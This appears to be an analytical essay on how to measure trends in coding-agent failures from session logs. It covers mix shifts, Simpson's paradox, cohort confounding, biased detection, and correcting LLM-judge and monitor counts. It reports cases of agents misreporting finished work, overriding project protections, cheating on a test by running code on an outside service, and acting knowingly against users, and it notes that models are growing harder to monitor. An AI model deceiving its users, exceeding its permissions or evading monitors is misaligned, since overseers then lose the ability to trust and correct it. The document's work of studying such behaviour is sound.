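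Bouke also calculates from developers' figures that agents coordinated outside their permitted scope about 47 times as often on tasks they never solved as on tasks they solved. Some of this difference could arise because an agent that can't solve a task may keep trying for longer, which gives it more chances to break the rules. A per-task comparison can't separate the effect of extra attempts from a higher chance of breaking the rules on each attempt.

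### What a log would need to record

To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to know whether a rule applied at each step, whether the agent broke it, and why the run ended. They can then compare the chance of a violation at the same step before and after the fix. If the fix only lets the agent get further, its chance of a violation on step 5 should stay the same, and most of the extra violations should come late. In the worked example, 39 of the 42 extra violations per 1,000 runs come after step 10. If the agent is now breaking rules to get past obstacles, its chance of a violation should rise on the steps just after an error, even early in a run.

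*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) shows how to fit a suitable model. It estimates the chance that an agent will make a claim that ends its run at each of up to 20 steps, given that it hasn't done so already:

ln[h/(1 − h)] = α_t + β × conditions.

Here h is the hazard at step t, α_t is the baseline for that step, and β measures the effect of the model and the experimental conditions. For the crash fix, the conditions could include whether a run came before or after the fix and whether the previous step produced an error.

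The separate baselines matter because the hazard may not be constant. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), the first unsafe act came within the agent's first two turns in 93 of 170 unsafe episodes. If the hazard is concentrated at the start of a run, preventing later crashes adds fewer violations than the worked example suggests. But this is again a share of failures. If every episode lasted four turns and the hazard were low and constant, about half of the first unsafe acts would still fall in the first two turns.

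Researchers should also compare runs on the same tasks, or at least on equally difficult ones. *Failure as a Process* (2026) cites Mehtiyev and Assunção's study of 9,374 agent runs. Longer runs are usually linked to failure, but the study found the opposite after controlling for task difficulty.

The log should also include blocked attempts. Bouke splits the hazard of an out-of-scope effect into the chance that the agent attempts one and the chance that the attempt succeeds. If an agent makes an attempt on 1% of steps and its permissions block four out of five attempts, the hazard is 0.2% per step. The two parts can influence each other, since an agent may try something else after a block.

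Few evaluations record enough information for this kind of analysis. Bouke examined 102 evaluations of agent safety and found that 87 recorded rule-breaking or out-of-scope effects, but only 20 of those also recorded safe stopping as a separate outcome. Bouke also found that 79 evaluations counted runs that reached their limit as ordinary failures. None of the 102 published all the information needed to estimate the competing hazards.

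Competing risks could explain part of the rising share of constraint violations in Tang and colleagues' sessions, but probably not most of it. Malformed commands and tool calls are the failures most likely to stop work early, but they are rare in the data, and an agent can usually carry on after writing faulty code. The labelled episodes aren't enough to test this, because many of the extra steps an agent takes when it isn't stopped early would be in the parts of long turns that the team cut.

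## Changes in users, tools and models behind the log

A failure log pools many agents and users, so its overall figures can change when people switch tools, even if every tool works as before. This is a mix shift, a change in an overall figure caused by a change in the proportions of the groups it covers. It could easily affect Tang and colleagues' trends, because their command-line sessions come mostly from the later months and fail in different ways from the editor sessions.

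### Both trends with no change in the agents

Suppose the study's figures stay fixed, at 0.132 failures per turn in editors (32.26% of them with a constraint violation) and 0.051 at the command line (49.49%), while editors go from 90% of all turns to 30%. The overall failure rate is the average of the two rates, weighted by turns:

before: 0.9 × 0.132 + 0.1 × 0.051 = 0.124

after: 0.3 × 0.132 + 0.7 × 0.051 = 0.075.

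| | 90% of turns in editors | 30% of turns in editors |
|---|---|---|
| All failures per turn | 0.124 | 0.075 |
| Constraint violations per turn | 0.041 | 0.030 |
| Constraint violations' share | 33% | 40% |
| Inaccurate self-reports per turn | 0.026 | 0.018 |
| Inaccurate self-reports' share | 21% | 23% |

In this example, total failures fall by 39%, and constraint violations and inaccurate self-reporting make up a larger share of them. These are the study's two main trends, but here they appear even though no agent has become better or worse at anything.

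The overall share of violations is also an average of the shares in the two settings, but each setting is weighted by its fraction of the failures, not of the turns. The command line accounts for 4% of the failures before the shift and 47% after it. These fractions can change even if nobody switches tools. Suppose half of all turns take place at the command line throughout, and the failure rate in editors halves. The command line's fraction of the failures then rises from 28% to 44%, and the overall share of violations rises from 37% to 40%, even though the share within each setting stays the same.

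### Simpson's paradox

A mix shift can even reverse a trend, so that a figure rises in every group but falls overall. This is a form of Simpson's paradox, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) defines as an association that appears, disappears or reverses when a population is divided into groups. In its opening example, half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients recover, but treated patients recover more often among both men (61% against 57%) and women (44% against 40%). The difference disappears in the total because women recover less often than men and make up 27 of the 40 treated patients but only 5 of the 12 untreated ones.

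Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, a higher percentage of recorded patients died in Italy than in China, yet within every age group the percentage was higher in China. Someone comparing how well the two countries treated their patients would reach opposite conclusions from the overall and age-specific figures.

In a failure log, the two time periods correspond to treated and untreated patients, and editors and the command line correspond to men and women. A reversal is impossible if the mix stays the same or if every group's later rate is below every group's earlier rate. For example, if agents in both settings ended up with fewer than 0.051 failures per turn, the overall rate must have fallen, whatever happened to the mix.

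The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites simulations suggesting that reversals occur in at most about 3% of randomly generated tables. This is only mildly reassuring for agent logs, because analysts can divide a log by tool, user, project or programming language, and the proportions within some of these categories change quickly.

### Holding the mix fixed

Demographers have dealt with this problem since the 1840s, because older populations have more deaths even when they are healthier at every age. They usually use direct standardisation, which applies each population's death rates to the same mix of ages. Curtin and Klein's *Direct Standardization (Age-Adjusted Death Rates)* gives a made-up example in which 60% of people in community A are 65 or older, compared with 10% in community B.

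| Deaths per 1,000 people | Community A | Community B |
|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 20 | 30 |
| 35 to 64 | 40 | 50 |
| 65 and over | 60 | 70 |
| Overall | 50 | 40 |
| Overall, with the same age mix | 42 | 52 |

The same method works for the coding agents. If we assume that 60% of turns take place in editors in both periods, the standardised failure rate is 0.6 × 0.132 + 0.4 × 0.051 = 0.0996 both before and after the shift, so the apparent improvement disappears. A different standard mix would give a different number, so standardised rates are useful only for comparisons.

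Standardisation works badly when trends differ between groups. Curtin and Klein describe a period when American cancer death rates were falling among younger people and rising among older people. Cancer mortality rose slightly or even fell when standardised to the relatively young population of 1940, but rose much more when standardised to the population of 1990.

Suppose failures in editors fell from 0.132 to 0.100 per turn, while those at the command line rose from 0.051 to 0.065. The overall failure rate would fall by 22% if the standard mix had 90% editor turns, but rise by 16% if it had 10%. Both calculations are correct, but neither summarises the change well, so it would be better to report the two settings separately. Standardising also calls for caution when counts are small. Curtin and Klein suggest, as a very rough guide, at least 25 deaths in total before standardising, so the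 11 hard-to-reverse episodes in the coding data would be too few.

### Dividing a change into two parts

Standardisation removes the effect of the mix, but it's often useful to know how large that effect was. The sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for this in 1955. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, set out its simplest version, which divides the change in an overall rate into a mix part and a rate part:

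mix part = sum over groups of (average rate × change in proportion)

rate part = sum over groups of (average proportion × change in rate).

The averages are over the two periods. In the example, the mix part is 0.132 × (−0.6) + 0.051 × 0.6 = −0.049 and the rate part is zero, so the change in mix accounts for the whole decline.

If the agents also improved, from 0.132 to 0.100 failures per turn in editors and from 0.051 to 0.040 at the command line, the overall rate would fall by 0.066, from 0.124 to 0.058. The change of tools would account for 0.042 of that decline (64%), and better performance within each setting would account for the other 0.024 (36%).

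That division depends partly on convention. The mix would account for 74% of the decline if we multiplied the changes in proportions by the first period's rates instead of the averages, and 55% if we used the second period's rates. The averages are a reasonable compromise, but a published decomposition should state which rates it uses.

Oaxaca and Sierminska point out that the method needs only the groups' proportions and rates. A company could therefore publish its turn counts and failure rates by tool without releasing transcripts, and outsiders could do the decomposition. The US Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* extends the approach to any number of factors, so the same calculation could cover tools, programming languages and users' experience together.

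A factor that strongly predicts failure doesn't necessarily explain a trend. The Census Bureau manual gives the example of race and poverty in the United States. Race may help predict whether a person is poor, but it explains little of the change in poverty between two years if the racial mix barely changed. Similarly, beginners might fail twice as often as experts, but if their share of turns stays the same, they contribute nothing to the part of the trend that comes from changes in the mix of users.

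### The trends within each setting

Because the growing number of command-line sessions could distort their trends, Tang and colleagues refitted the trend in each category's share separately for editors and the command line. The table compares their results with the change that the made-up mix shift would produce. "Not significant" means that random variation could plausibly account for the trend.

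| Category | Share under the mix shift alone | All sessions | Editors | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint violations | 33.0% → 40.4% | up | up | up |
| Inaccurate self-reporting | 20.6% → 23.3% | up | up, not significant | up, not significant |
| Misread intent | 28.2% → 26.5% | down | up, not significant | up, not significant |
| Faulty code | 22.3% → 16.1% | down | down | down, not significant |
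| Wrong diagnosis of the project | 12.6% → 11.1% | down | down | down, not significant |
| Going beyond the request | 11.3% → 9.7% | down | down | down, not significant |

The mix shift correctly predicts the direction of all six overall trends, so we can't tell from those trends whether the agents changed. The last two columns are much more informative.

Constraint violations made up a growing share of failures both in editors and on the command line, and both trends were significant. A move from editors to the command line therefore can't fully explain the rise.

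The rise in constraint violations at the command line could still come from another change in the mix of sessions. Until January 2026, all of the study's command-line sessions came from SpecStory, a tool that exports chat histories. After that, the study also included sessions from SWE-chat. Constraint violations appear in 44.75% of the failures in SpecStory's command-line sessions and 49.49% of those in the two sources combined, so their share in the SWE-chat sessions must be even higher. Adding SWE-chat in the last four months would therefore push the command-line trend upward even if the share within each source stayed the same.

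The rise in the editor sessions is the better evidence because those sessions all came from SpecStory. But SpecStory didn't record the agent in 71% of them, so changes in the mix of agents could still explain some of the rise. The team also couldn't compare models, because SpecStory doesn't record the model and Anthropic's Claude models produced 94.9% of the annotated responses in the SWE-chat sessions.

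The evidence on inaccurate self-reporting is weaker. Its share trended upward in both settings, but neither trend was significant. One reason may be that each setting has less data than the whole, and the lack of a significant result doesn't rule out a rise. But the editor sessions were numerous enough to show significant trends in four other categories. Much of the overall rise in inaccurate self-reporting may therefore come from the growth of command-line use. Tang and colleagues correctly say that the trends they highlight kept their direction within each setting, but a reader of the abstract would probably think the evidence for the two growing categories was equally strong.

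Misread intent looks like a case of Simpson's paradox. Its share fell significantly overall but trended upward within both editors and the command line. This is probably because use shifted toward the command line, where misread intent makes up 24% of episodes, compared with 28% in editors. In the made-up mix shift, its overall share would fall by 1.8 percentage points, or by about 0.8 points if it also gained one point within each setting. The upward trends weren't significant, though, so its share may have been flat in both settings.

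The published table gives only the direction of each trend within the settings, not its slope, so readers can't tell how much of the overall rise in violations comes from changes in the mix of settings.

### How much of the decline could be mix

Tang and colleagues' fitted line for total failures falls by 0.000264 per turn each day, or about 0.12 failures per turn over the roughly 453 days from February 2025 to April 2026. The gap between editors and the command line is 0.081, so even if every developer had moved from one to the other, the switch would explain only about two-thirds of the fitted decline. The shift from 90% to 30% would explain about two-fifths.

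The 0.081 is a difference between averages for the whole period, and the gap could have been wider in some months, so we can't conclude that at least a third of the decline reflects better agents. The 0.081 and the size of the decline may also come from different weightings of the data. If the published failure rates pool all turns, the average for the whole dataset is about 0.085 per turn, so the fitted line falls by more than the average rate. This could happen if early days with few turns and many failures influenced the line as much as later, busier days.

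The remaining decline could also come from other changes within each setting, such as new users, easier projects or different agents. The team refitted the shares by setting but not the total failures per turn, so the study doesn't establish whether that total fell within editors or within the command line. Tang and colleagues have published their labels and the session-level data for the whole dataset, so another researcher could fit those two trends without rereading the transcripts.

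### SWE-chat's changing population

SWE-chat shows how quickly the users recorded in a log can change. It grows automatically as more developers install Entire, its recording tool. Entire's maker launched the tool publicly on 10 February 2026, but the data begin in January, so the earliest sessions probably come mostly from people close to the company. The company's own code repository still supplies about 16% of all sessions.

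Between the April and September releases, Baumann and colleagues' dataset more than tripled in size, added many repositories and became less dominated by Claude Code. Coding efficiency, the percentage of agent-written code that developers saved, rose from 44.3% to 59.4%.

Developers also began to leave more of the coding to the agents. Baumann and colleagues call a session "vibe coding" if the agent wrote more than 99% of the code the developer saved. Such sessions grew from under 20% of the total in February to over 50% in recent months. Coding efficiency is 65.0% in vibe-coding sessions and 55.9% in sessions where the human and the agent both wrote code, so the growth of vibe coding would raise overall efficiency even if efficiency within each kind of session stayed the same.

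A shift from shared work to vibe coding can't account for the whole increase. A complete switch would add 9.1 percentage points at those rates, but the increase between the releases was 15.1 points. The gap between the two kinds of session is also hard to interpret because, as Baumann and colleagues note, people who leave all the writing to an agent may also check its work less carefully.

If the September release still contains the April data, comparing releases also understates how much the newer sessions differ from the older ones. Suppose the April sessions produced a third of the agent-written code in the later release and kept their efficiency of 44.3%. The newer sessions would then need an efficiency of about 67% to bring the overall figure to 59.4%. It would be better to compare sessions by the month they took place.

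The same change in working habits can make agents look worse on another measure. An automated scanner found that vibe-coded changes introduced 0.47 security weaknesses per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 for shared work. If vibe coding went from 5% to 25% of the lines and shared work made up the rest, the overall rate would rise by 39%, from 0.166 to 0.230, even if the rate for each kind of work stayed the same.

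By contrast, developers using Claude Code pushed back after roughly 46% of prompts, whichever mode they used. Growth in vibe coding should therefore have little effect on the pushback rate, which stayed fairly stable from January to September. But pushback varies by topic, reaching 74% for work on user interfaces and for one group of version-control problems. Entire's own repository supplied 61% of the prompts in that version-control group, so the overall pushback rate could fall as the repository's share of the dataset shrinks.

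Missing sessions can also distort a trend. SWE-chat leaves out sessions that developers abandoned completely. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if these rose from 10% to 30% of all sessions and each deserved a zero, the true average success rating would fall from 65.9 to 51.2 while the recorded average stayed at 73.2. If abandonment fell from 30% to 10% instead, the recorded average would hide an equally large improvement.

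Chat products change in similar ways. In *Learning curves*, a report on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) found that the share of personal conversations on its website rose from 35% to 42% between November 2025 and February 2026, while coursework fell from 19% to 12%. Some students were on holiday during the February sample, a wave of new sign-ups had brought in more casual users, and coding was moving from the website to other products. The website's failure rate would have changed over those three months even if Claude hadn't. Transluce also found different rates of misbehaviour in the two groups of users it studied.

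### Models, months and experience

Even with perfect records of who used which tool, it would be hard to separate the effects of improving models, growing user experience and the arrival of new users, because these changes happen at the same time. Researchers who study ageing call attempts to do this age-period-cohort analysis. *Mental health over the life course* repeats a well-known illustration in which a senior worker blames constant tiredness on getting old, an age effect. A junior colleague suggests that it has been a stressful year for the business, a period effect. On hearing that the junior colleague is exhausted too, the senior worker complains that young people today are less hardy, a cohort effect.

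For an agent's users, age corresponds to months of experience, period to the calendar month, and cohort to the month a person started. *An Assessment and Extension of the Mechanism-Based Approach to the Identification of Age-Period-Cohort Models* explains that cohort effects often come from shared early experiences. For example, people who learned to work with weak early agents might keep writing detailed rules long after newer users have stopped.

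The three quantities can't vary independently, because

months of experience = calendar month − starting month.

Suppose the logs reveal two facts. Each user's failure rate falls by about 3% a month, and in any given month, people who started one month later than others have a failure rate about 1% higher. At least three explanations fit these facts equally well:

| Explanation | Effect of a month's experience | Effect of a calendar month | Effect of starting a month later |
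|---|---|---|---|
| Agents improve, and newcomers are less skilled | 0 | −3% | +1% |
| Agents improve, and users learn | −1% | −2% | 0 |
| Users learn, and newcomers are more skilled | −3% | 0 | −2% |

Agents improve by 3% a month in the first row and not at all in the last. *Some simulations of age-period-cohort analysis applying Bayesian regularization* gives the general rule. We can add any amount to the slopes for experience and starting month, subtract the same amount from the slope for the calendar month, and get exactly the same predictions. More data won't help, because every additional session satisfies the same equation.

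Analysts can force an answer by assuming, for example, that starting month has no effect, but the assumption then determines the result. *Time-to-event estimation of birth prevalence trends* describes a study of rising autism diagnoses that used such an assumption to separate changes in diagnosis from changes between birth years. A critic pointed out that the study's method could just as easily have produced the opposite conclusion.

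Model generations create a similar problem, because the calendar month equals a model's release month plus the months since its release. If everyone switched to each new model on the day it came out, a fall in failures that month could come from the new model or from anything else that changed at the same time, such as the software or the kind of work people did.

Anthropic's report gives an example from one week of February 2026. Claude judged that people who had signed up at least six months earlier succeeded about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. The difference was about 3 points within the same narrowly defined tasks, and about 4 after the analysts also allowed for the model, country and type of use. So experienced users don't do better just because they bring easier tasks. But a single week of data can't show whether people improved with experience or early adopters differed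 from later ones to begin with. The sample also leaves out people who signed up early, had poor results and gave up. Anthropic acknowledges both limits and expects to separate these explanations better as it collects more data.

Only the linear trends in the three effects are inseparable. If failures drop suddenly in every group of users in the same month, neither steady learning nor a gradual change in who signs up can explain it. Sudden changes are therefore better evidence about agents than slow trends are.

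### Comparisons that help

Following the same users over time removes changes caused by new users arriving. In the example, a given user's failure rate falls by 3% a month under every explanation, so this method measures what users experience but can't separate their learning from the agent's improvement. SWE-chat has 589 users, 78% of whom contributed more than one session, so researchers could try the method there. They would need to watch for dropouts, since the users who stay may be the ones whose agents work best.

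Comparing several models in the same month holds the date fixed, but people choose models to suit their tasks. Among paying users of Anthropic's website, 55% of computing and mathematical tasks went to Opus, the company's most capable class of model, compared with 45% of educational tasks. If better models get harder tasks, they will seem more prone to failure than they would if every model got the same tasks. A company could avoid this by assigning models to sessions at random, and researchers can replay the same prompts on several models.

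When users can't be randomly assigned to models, a staggered release can help estimate a new model's effect. Suppose a new model reaches the command-line version of a tool in March and the editor version in May. Between February and April, constraint violations fall from 25 to 18 per 1,000 turns at the command line and from 43 to 41 in editors. If command-line violations would have fallen by 2 per 1,000 turns without the new model, as they did in editors, the new model prevented about 5 per 1,000. If they would have fallen by the same percentage as in editors, it prevented about 6. Either estimate could be wrong if something else changed at the command line in March. The May release provides a check, because violations in editors should drop then if the new model reduces them.

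## What gets noticed, and what gets called deception

A trend can also come from changes in how well people and programs detect failures. Suppose an agent makes 100 coding errors and violates constraints 100 times in each of two periods. Users notice 90% of the violations in both periods, but the share of coding errors they notice falls from 80% to 40% because they have started to accept code without reading it.

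| | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Coding errors noticed | 80 | 40 |
| Constraint violations noticed | 90 | 90 |
| All failures noticed | 170 | 130 |
| Violations' share of noticed failures | 53% | 69% |

Visible failures fall by 24% and violations' share of them rises by 16 percentage points, although the agent hasn't changed. Users are worse off because they now miss 60 coding errors instead of 20.

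The ratio of violations to coding errors in the log depends on two things:

recorded ratio = actual ratio × (chance of noticing a violation ÷ chance of noticing a coding error).

Uneven detection creates a false trend only if the unevenness changes, as it does in the example, where the fraction in brackets doubles. If users had noticed 90% of violations and 40% of coding errors all along, the violations' share would have been too high in both periods, but it wouldn't have risen.

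### Failures without a complaint

Tang and colleagues acknowledge that relying on pushback misses some kinds of failure more than others. Developers tend to object in writing when an agent breaks a rule or does work they didn't request, but they may fix a small coding error in the editor without comment.

Whether the study counted an episode often depended on whether the developer complained. Its second pass discarded 13,778 proposed episodes, about 39% of them (roughly 5,300) because the language model had objected to something the developer hadn't. Many of these were probably false alarms, since the developer may have been happy with the result. Others may be failures the developer overlooked or quietly repaired. Another researcher could use the published labels to check whether the share discarded for this reason grew over time. If it did, developers may have become less likely to complain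 about the same behaviour.

The measured rate also depends on how a complaint is defined. Baumann and colleagues found pushback in 41% of turns in an early version of SWE-chat, while Tang and colleagues found about 5 failure episodes per 100 command-line turns. The figures are compatible because one failure can provoke several complaints, and Tang and colleagues require quotations that support a specific failure. But a small change in the definition could easily affect the rate more than a real change in the agent's behavior.

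Detection of errors may have risen or fallen. Developers who leave all the coding to an agent probably read less of its code and so notice fewer errors, which would raise the violations' share. But they also stop fixing errors by hand and have to ask the agent for each repair. Those requests appear in the log, which would lower the violations' share.

Less checking would also explain the growth of constraint violations better than the growth of inaccurate self-reporting. When an agent keeps asking for confirmation after the developer told it to stop, the developer sees the violation without having to check for it. A false report is usually discovered only when someone checks it. In one of Tang and colleagues' cases, a developer asked for a full check of a task, and the agent reported that all ten parts were complete. The developer then tried the feature and got an error because a database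 column was missing. If the developer hadn't tried it, the log would contain neither the bug nor the false report.

Reading whole transcripts removes the need to rely on complaints. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used a language model to look for misbehaviour whether or not the user objected. In one session, an agent repeatedly merged its own changes and overrode the project's protections, and the user just asked it to save more changes. Counting complaints would miss this, though Transluce points out that the user may have found the shortcut convenient.

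### False alarms on rare behaviour

A program that reads every transcript also makes mistakes, and these matter most when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a language model judge checks 10,000 sessions for deception, catching 90% of the deceptive ones (its sensitivity) and wrongly flagging 1% of the honest ones (its false-positive rate).

If 100 sessions are deceptive, the judge flags 90 of them plus 99 of the 9,900 honest sessions, for a total of 189. If only 10 are deceptive, it flags 9 of them plus about 100 honest sessions, for a total of 109. Suppose other failures, which we can count without error, fall from 2,000 to 500 over the same period.

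| | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive sessions | 100 | 10 |
| Flagged sessions | 189 | 109 |
| Flags that are correct | 48% | 8% |
| Other failures | 2,000 | 500 |
| Deception's real share of failures | 4.8% | 2.0% |
| Flagged share of failures | 8.6% | 17.9% |

Deception falls by 90%, but flags fall by 42%. Deception's share of failures more than halves, but a chart based on flags would show that share doubling to 18%. Even if the agent became perfectly honest, the judge would still flag about 100 sessions.

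Precision, the fraction of flags that are correct, therefore depends on how common the behaviour is. Tang and colleagues' hand check found an average precision of 93% over the whole period. If false alarms stayed equally common while real failures halved, precision would fall from 93% to 87%.

### Correcting the count

Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction for screening tests in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets it out for AI judges. Let θ be the real fraction of deceptive sessions, p the flagged fraction, q₁ the sensitivity and q₀ the specificity, which is the fraction of honest sessions that the judge correctly passes. The flags consist of correct ones and false alarms:

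p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) ÷ (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

In the first period of the example, this is (0.0189 − 0.01) ÷ 0.89 = 0.01, or 100 sessions. In the second it is (0.0109 − 0.01) ÷ 0.89 = 0.001, or 10 sessions. The correction recovers both numbers because we know exactly how often the judge is wrong.

Researchers normally have to estimate those error rates from a calibration set, which is a hand-labelled sample. When the behaviour is rare, small errors in these estimates matter a great deal. If the false-positive rate were 0.9% instead of 1%, 109 flags would imply 21 deceptive sessions. If it were 1.1%, the estimate would fall slightly below zero. Measuring the rate to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 38,000 hand-labelled honest sessions, nearly four times as many as the judge is checking.

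Sensitivity matters much less here. An error of one percentage point in the false-positive rate shifts the second estimate by about 112 sessions, while the same error in sensitivity shifts it by about 0.1. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a method for dividing the hand labelling between the two kinds of case to make the confidence interval as short as possible. For rare deception, most of the labelling should go into checking honest sessions.

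*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the correction. To estimate how often different reviewers of a scientific paper made similar points, the researchers had GPT-5.4 compare 65,704 pairs. On 164 pairs with known answers, it correctly matched 61 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of the 94 others, a false-positive rate of 3.2%. Whenever it matched less than 3.2% of pairs, the researchers set the corrected estimate to zero. With only 94 dissimilar pairs, the real false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 9%, so the researchers varied the error rates as well as resampling whole papers when they calculated confidence intervals.

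The correction also works badly when the judge is weak. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate becomes unstable when the denominator, q₀ + q₁ − 1, is small. For example, a judge that catches 30% of cases and wrongly flags 20% of the rest has a denominator of 0.1, and dividing by 0.1 makes any sampling error in the flagged fraction ten times as large.

The correction doesn't help when a weak judge flags nothing. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that handle transactions for real customers, the judge caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. In one batch it flagged nothing, and no formula can recover the number of failures from a count of zero. The same problem applies at OpenAI, where there were no top-level alerts. If the monitor caught only a fifth of such cases, the upper limit on their rate would rise from about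 one in 6.7 million runs to about one in 1.3 million.

Another family of methods starts from the hand-labelled sample and uses the judge to improve it. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes one version, PPI++:

estimate = hand-labelled rate + λ × (judge's rate in all sessions − judge's rate in the labelled sample).

The number λ controls how much weight the judge gets, and researchers choose it to make the estimate as precise as possible. Suppose people find deception in 2% of a random sample of sessions, and the judge flags 3% of that sample but 2.6% of all sessions. The sample probably contained slightly more deception than average, so with λ = 1 the estimate falls by the 0.4-point difference between the judge's two rates, from 2% to 1.6%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead proposes constrained maximum likelihood, which finds the failure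 rate that best fits all the labels while limiting how unreliable the judge can be.

For trends, the hardest assumption to justify is that the judge's accuracy stays the same. Suppose 100 sessions are deceptive in both periods, but later agents write more convincing reports and the judge's sensitivity drops from 90% to 45%. It then flags 144 sessions instead of 189. An analyst who still uses the old sensitivity would estimate 49 deceptive sessions and report that deception had halved. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* makes the same point about models, that one calibration set can serve several only if the judge is equally accurate on all of them. A study that covers more than a year of rapidly changing agents should therefore label a fresh sample for each period.

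Researchers had few public examples on which to measure a monitor's accuracy, so METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, released *MALT* (2025), a dataset of 10,919 labelled transcripts. It covers software and research tasks and includes both natural misbehaviour and misbehaviour that METR prompted. Researchers can use it to compare monitors, but the error rates they measure on it may not carry over to ordinary users' sessions.

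### When the observer changes

Monitors change as often as agents do. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) revised its monitor for cheating several times to reduce false alarms, and it treats the resulting counts as lower bounds because the monitor may still miss cases. One case also came to light through a security alert. A setup error had made a test impossible, and the model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service, which set off the alert.

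Revising a monitor improves it but can make its new counts incomparable with the old ones. Suppose a revision halves the false-positive rate in the example from 1% to 0.5%, and 100 sessions are deceptive both before and after. Flags fall from 189 to about 140, a drop of 26%, with no change in the agents. Using a better model as the monitor can also raise the count. Transluce found that larger judges could catch some lies by omission, such as a claim that code was ready to merge when the agent had skipped a required review. These are hard to spot because the judge has to search the whole transcript to check that something is missing. The solution is to run the new monitor on the old transcripts and publish both series where they overlap.

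Retrospective searches for incidents have a similar weakness. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent knowingly acted against its user's intentions. Of these, 18 came from METR's own evaluations, 24 from public documents that METR searched with an AI agent, and 2 from companies that shared them anonymously. Of the 24 public cases, 13 involve Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, 7 involve Claude Opus 4.7 and 1 involves Claude Opus 4.6.

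The difference between the two Opus models could be real, but we can't tell from these counts. METR included only incidents that a document described in enough detail, so a model with a more candid report gets more entries. METR had also found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests, and included those it considered most interesting after a quick review. Of the 44 incidents, 25 (57%) involve both overreach and deception, but that share mostly reflects what METR found interesting and what companies chose to describe.

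None of the agents in the catalogue effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all of them. But an agent that successfully hid its actions would be unlikely to appear in such a catalogue. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed much more severe incidents or kept them private.

### When a category widens

People can also change what they count as a failure without realising it. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018), 21 students judged whether each of 1,000 dots, shown one at a time and ranging from very purple to very blue, was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue ones rarer for some of the students, who then began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. Students who saw a stable mix didn't change their judgments.

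The effect persisted when Levari and colleagues warned people that blue dots would become rarer, and when they told people to be consistent and paid them for it. It occurred whether the change was gradual or sudden, and it reversed when blue dots became more common. It also occurred with more complex judgements. As threatening faces became rarer, people saw more neutral faces as threatening. In the last of the seven studies, people reviewed 240 research proposals, and as unethical ones became rarer, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

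Developers make judgements of this kind when they complain about an agent. If the agent rarely breaks the program any more, they may start to complain about replies in the wrong format. Complaints would then fall more slowly than failures, and minor rule-breaking could make up a larger share of them.

This is plausible, but the laboratory results don't settle it. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021), 51 people judged whether dots were blue while the proportion of blue ones fell from 50% to 10%. Without feedback, they widened the category, as in the earlier study. When the computer told them after each dot whether they were right, they narrowed it. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice they are saying "blue" less often and compensate, while people with feedback notice when they have wrongly called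 a dot blue.

Developers get quick feedback on coding errors by running the code, but nobody tells them whether their complaints about broken rules were fair. If the laboratory results applied to developers, they would become slower to report bugs and quicker to report violations. Feedback wouldn't simply correct human labellers' judgments, since in the laboratory it reversed the shift instead of removing it. Mixing the transcripts from all periods and hiding their dates would be safer, because labellers wouldn't see failures becoming rarer.

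An AI judge that reads each session separately, as in Tang and colleagues' extraction, can't react to a decline across sessions. A judge that reads many sessions in one conversation might, but nobody seems to have tested this with a language model. A suitable test would present the same borderline sessions after a series of clear failures and again after a series of clean sessions.

The closest evidence comes from *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, in which Albrecht and Spektor trained a small neural network with a short-term memory on a sequence where one category became rare. The network made the opposite error to people. It recognised only 61% of the items in the rare category, though 99% of the items it assigned to that category belonged there. Albrecht and Spektor note that models trained for overall accuracy generally favour the more common category. If a judge behaved this way, it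 would miss more cases as deception became rarer, and the decline would look steeper than it was. But the network is very small, so it is weak evidence about modern language models.

*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) offers indirect evidence about language models as judges. Most of the judges it tested kept their verdicts on a large majority of examples even after receiving new information about the context. They changed their verdicts more often on examples with unusual wording, where they probably had less prior knowledge. This suggests that AI judges may resist the drift that affects people. But such rigidity is a drawback when judging constraint violations, because whether an action breaks a rule depends on what the particular user said. A rigid judge might ignore a developer's odd but explicit rule.

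Deceptive or rule-breaking failures can also become more common while the recorded count stays flat or falls, if models become harder to monitor. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that advanced models are becoming harder to monitor, based on tests by the UK AI Security Institute.

### What a log can show about deception

Even a correctly identified false statement can have very different explanations. Suppose an agent tells its user that all the tests pass. The table separates four things that people might call deception.

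| | What the agent did | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| False report | Said something untrue | The statement and the real test result |
| Careless overclaim | Claimed more than it had checked | A complete record of what it ran and read before the claim |
| Knowing misstatement | Had the contrary result and made the claim anyway | Signs that it registered the result, ideally in its written reasoning |
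| Covert pursuit of a goal | Worked toward something the user didn't want and hid it | Linked actions and concealment, and usually experiments too |

An agent may say that tests pass without running them and happen to be right. A study that looks only for false statements would miss this overclaim. A failing result in the log doesn't prove that the agent knowingly misreported it, because the agent might have misread a long output. The agent's written reasoning helps show whether it knew, but that reasoning may leave out or misstate what led to its answer.

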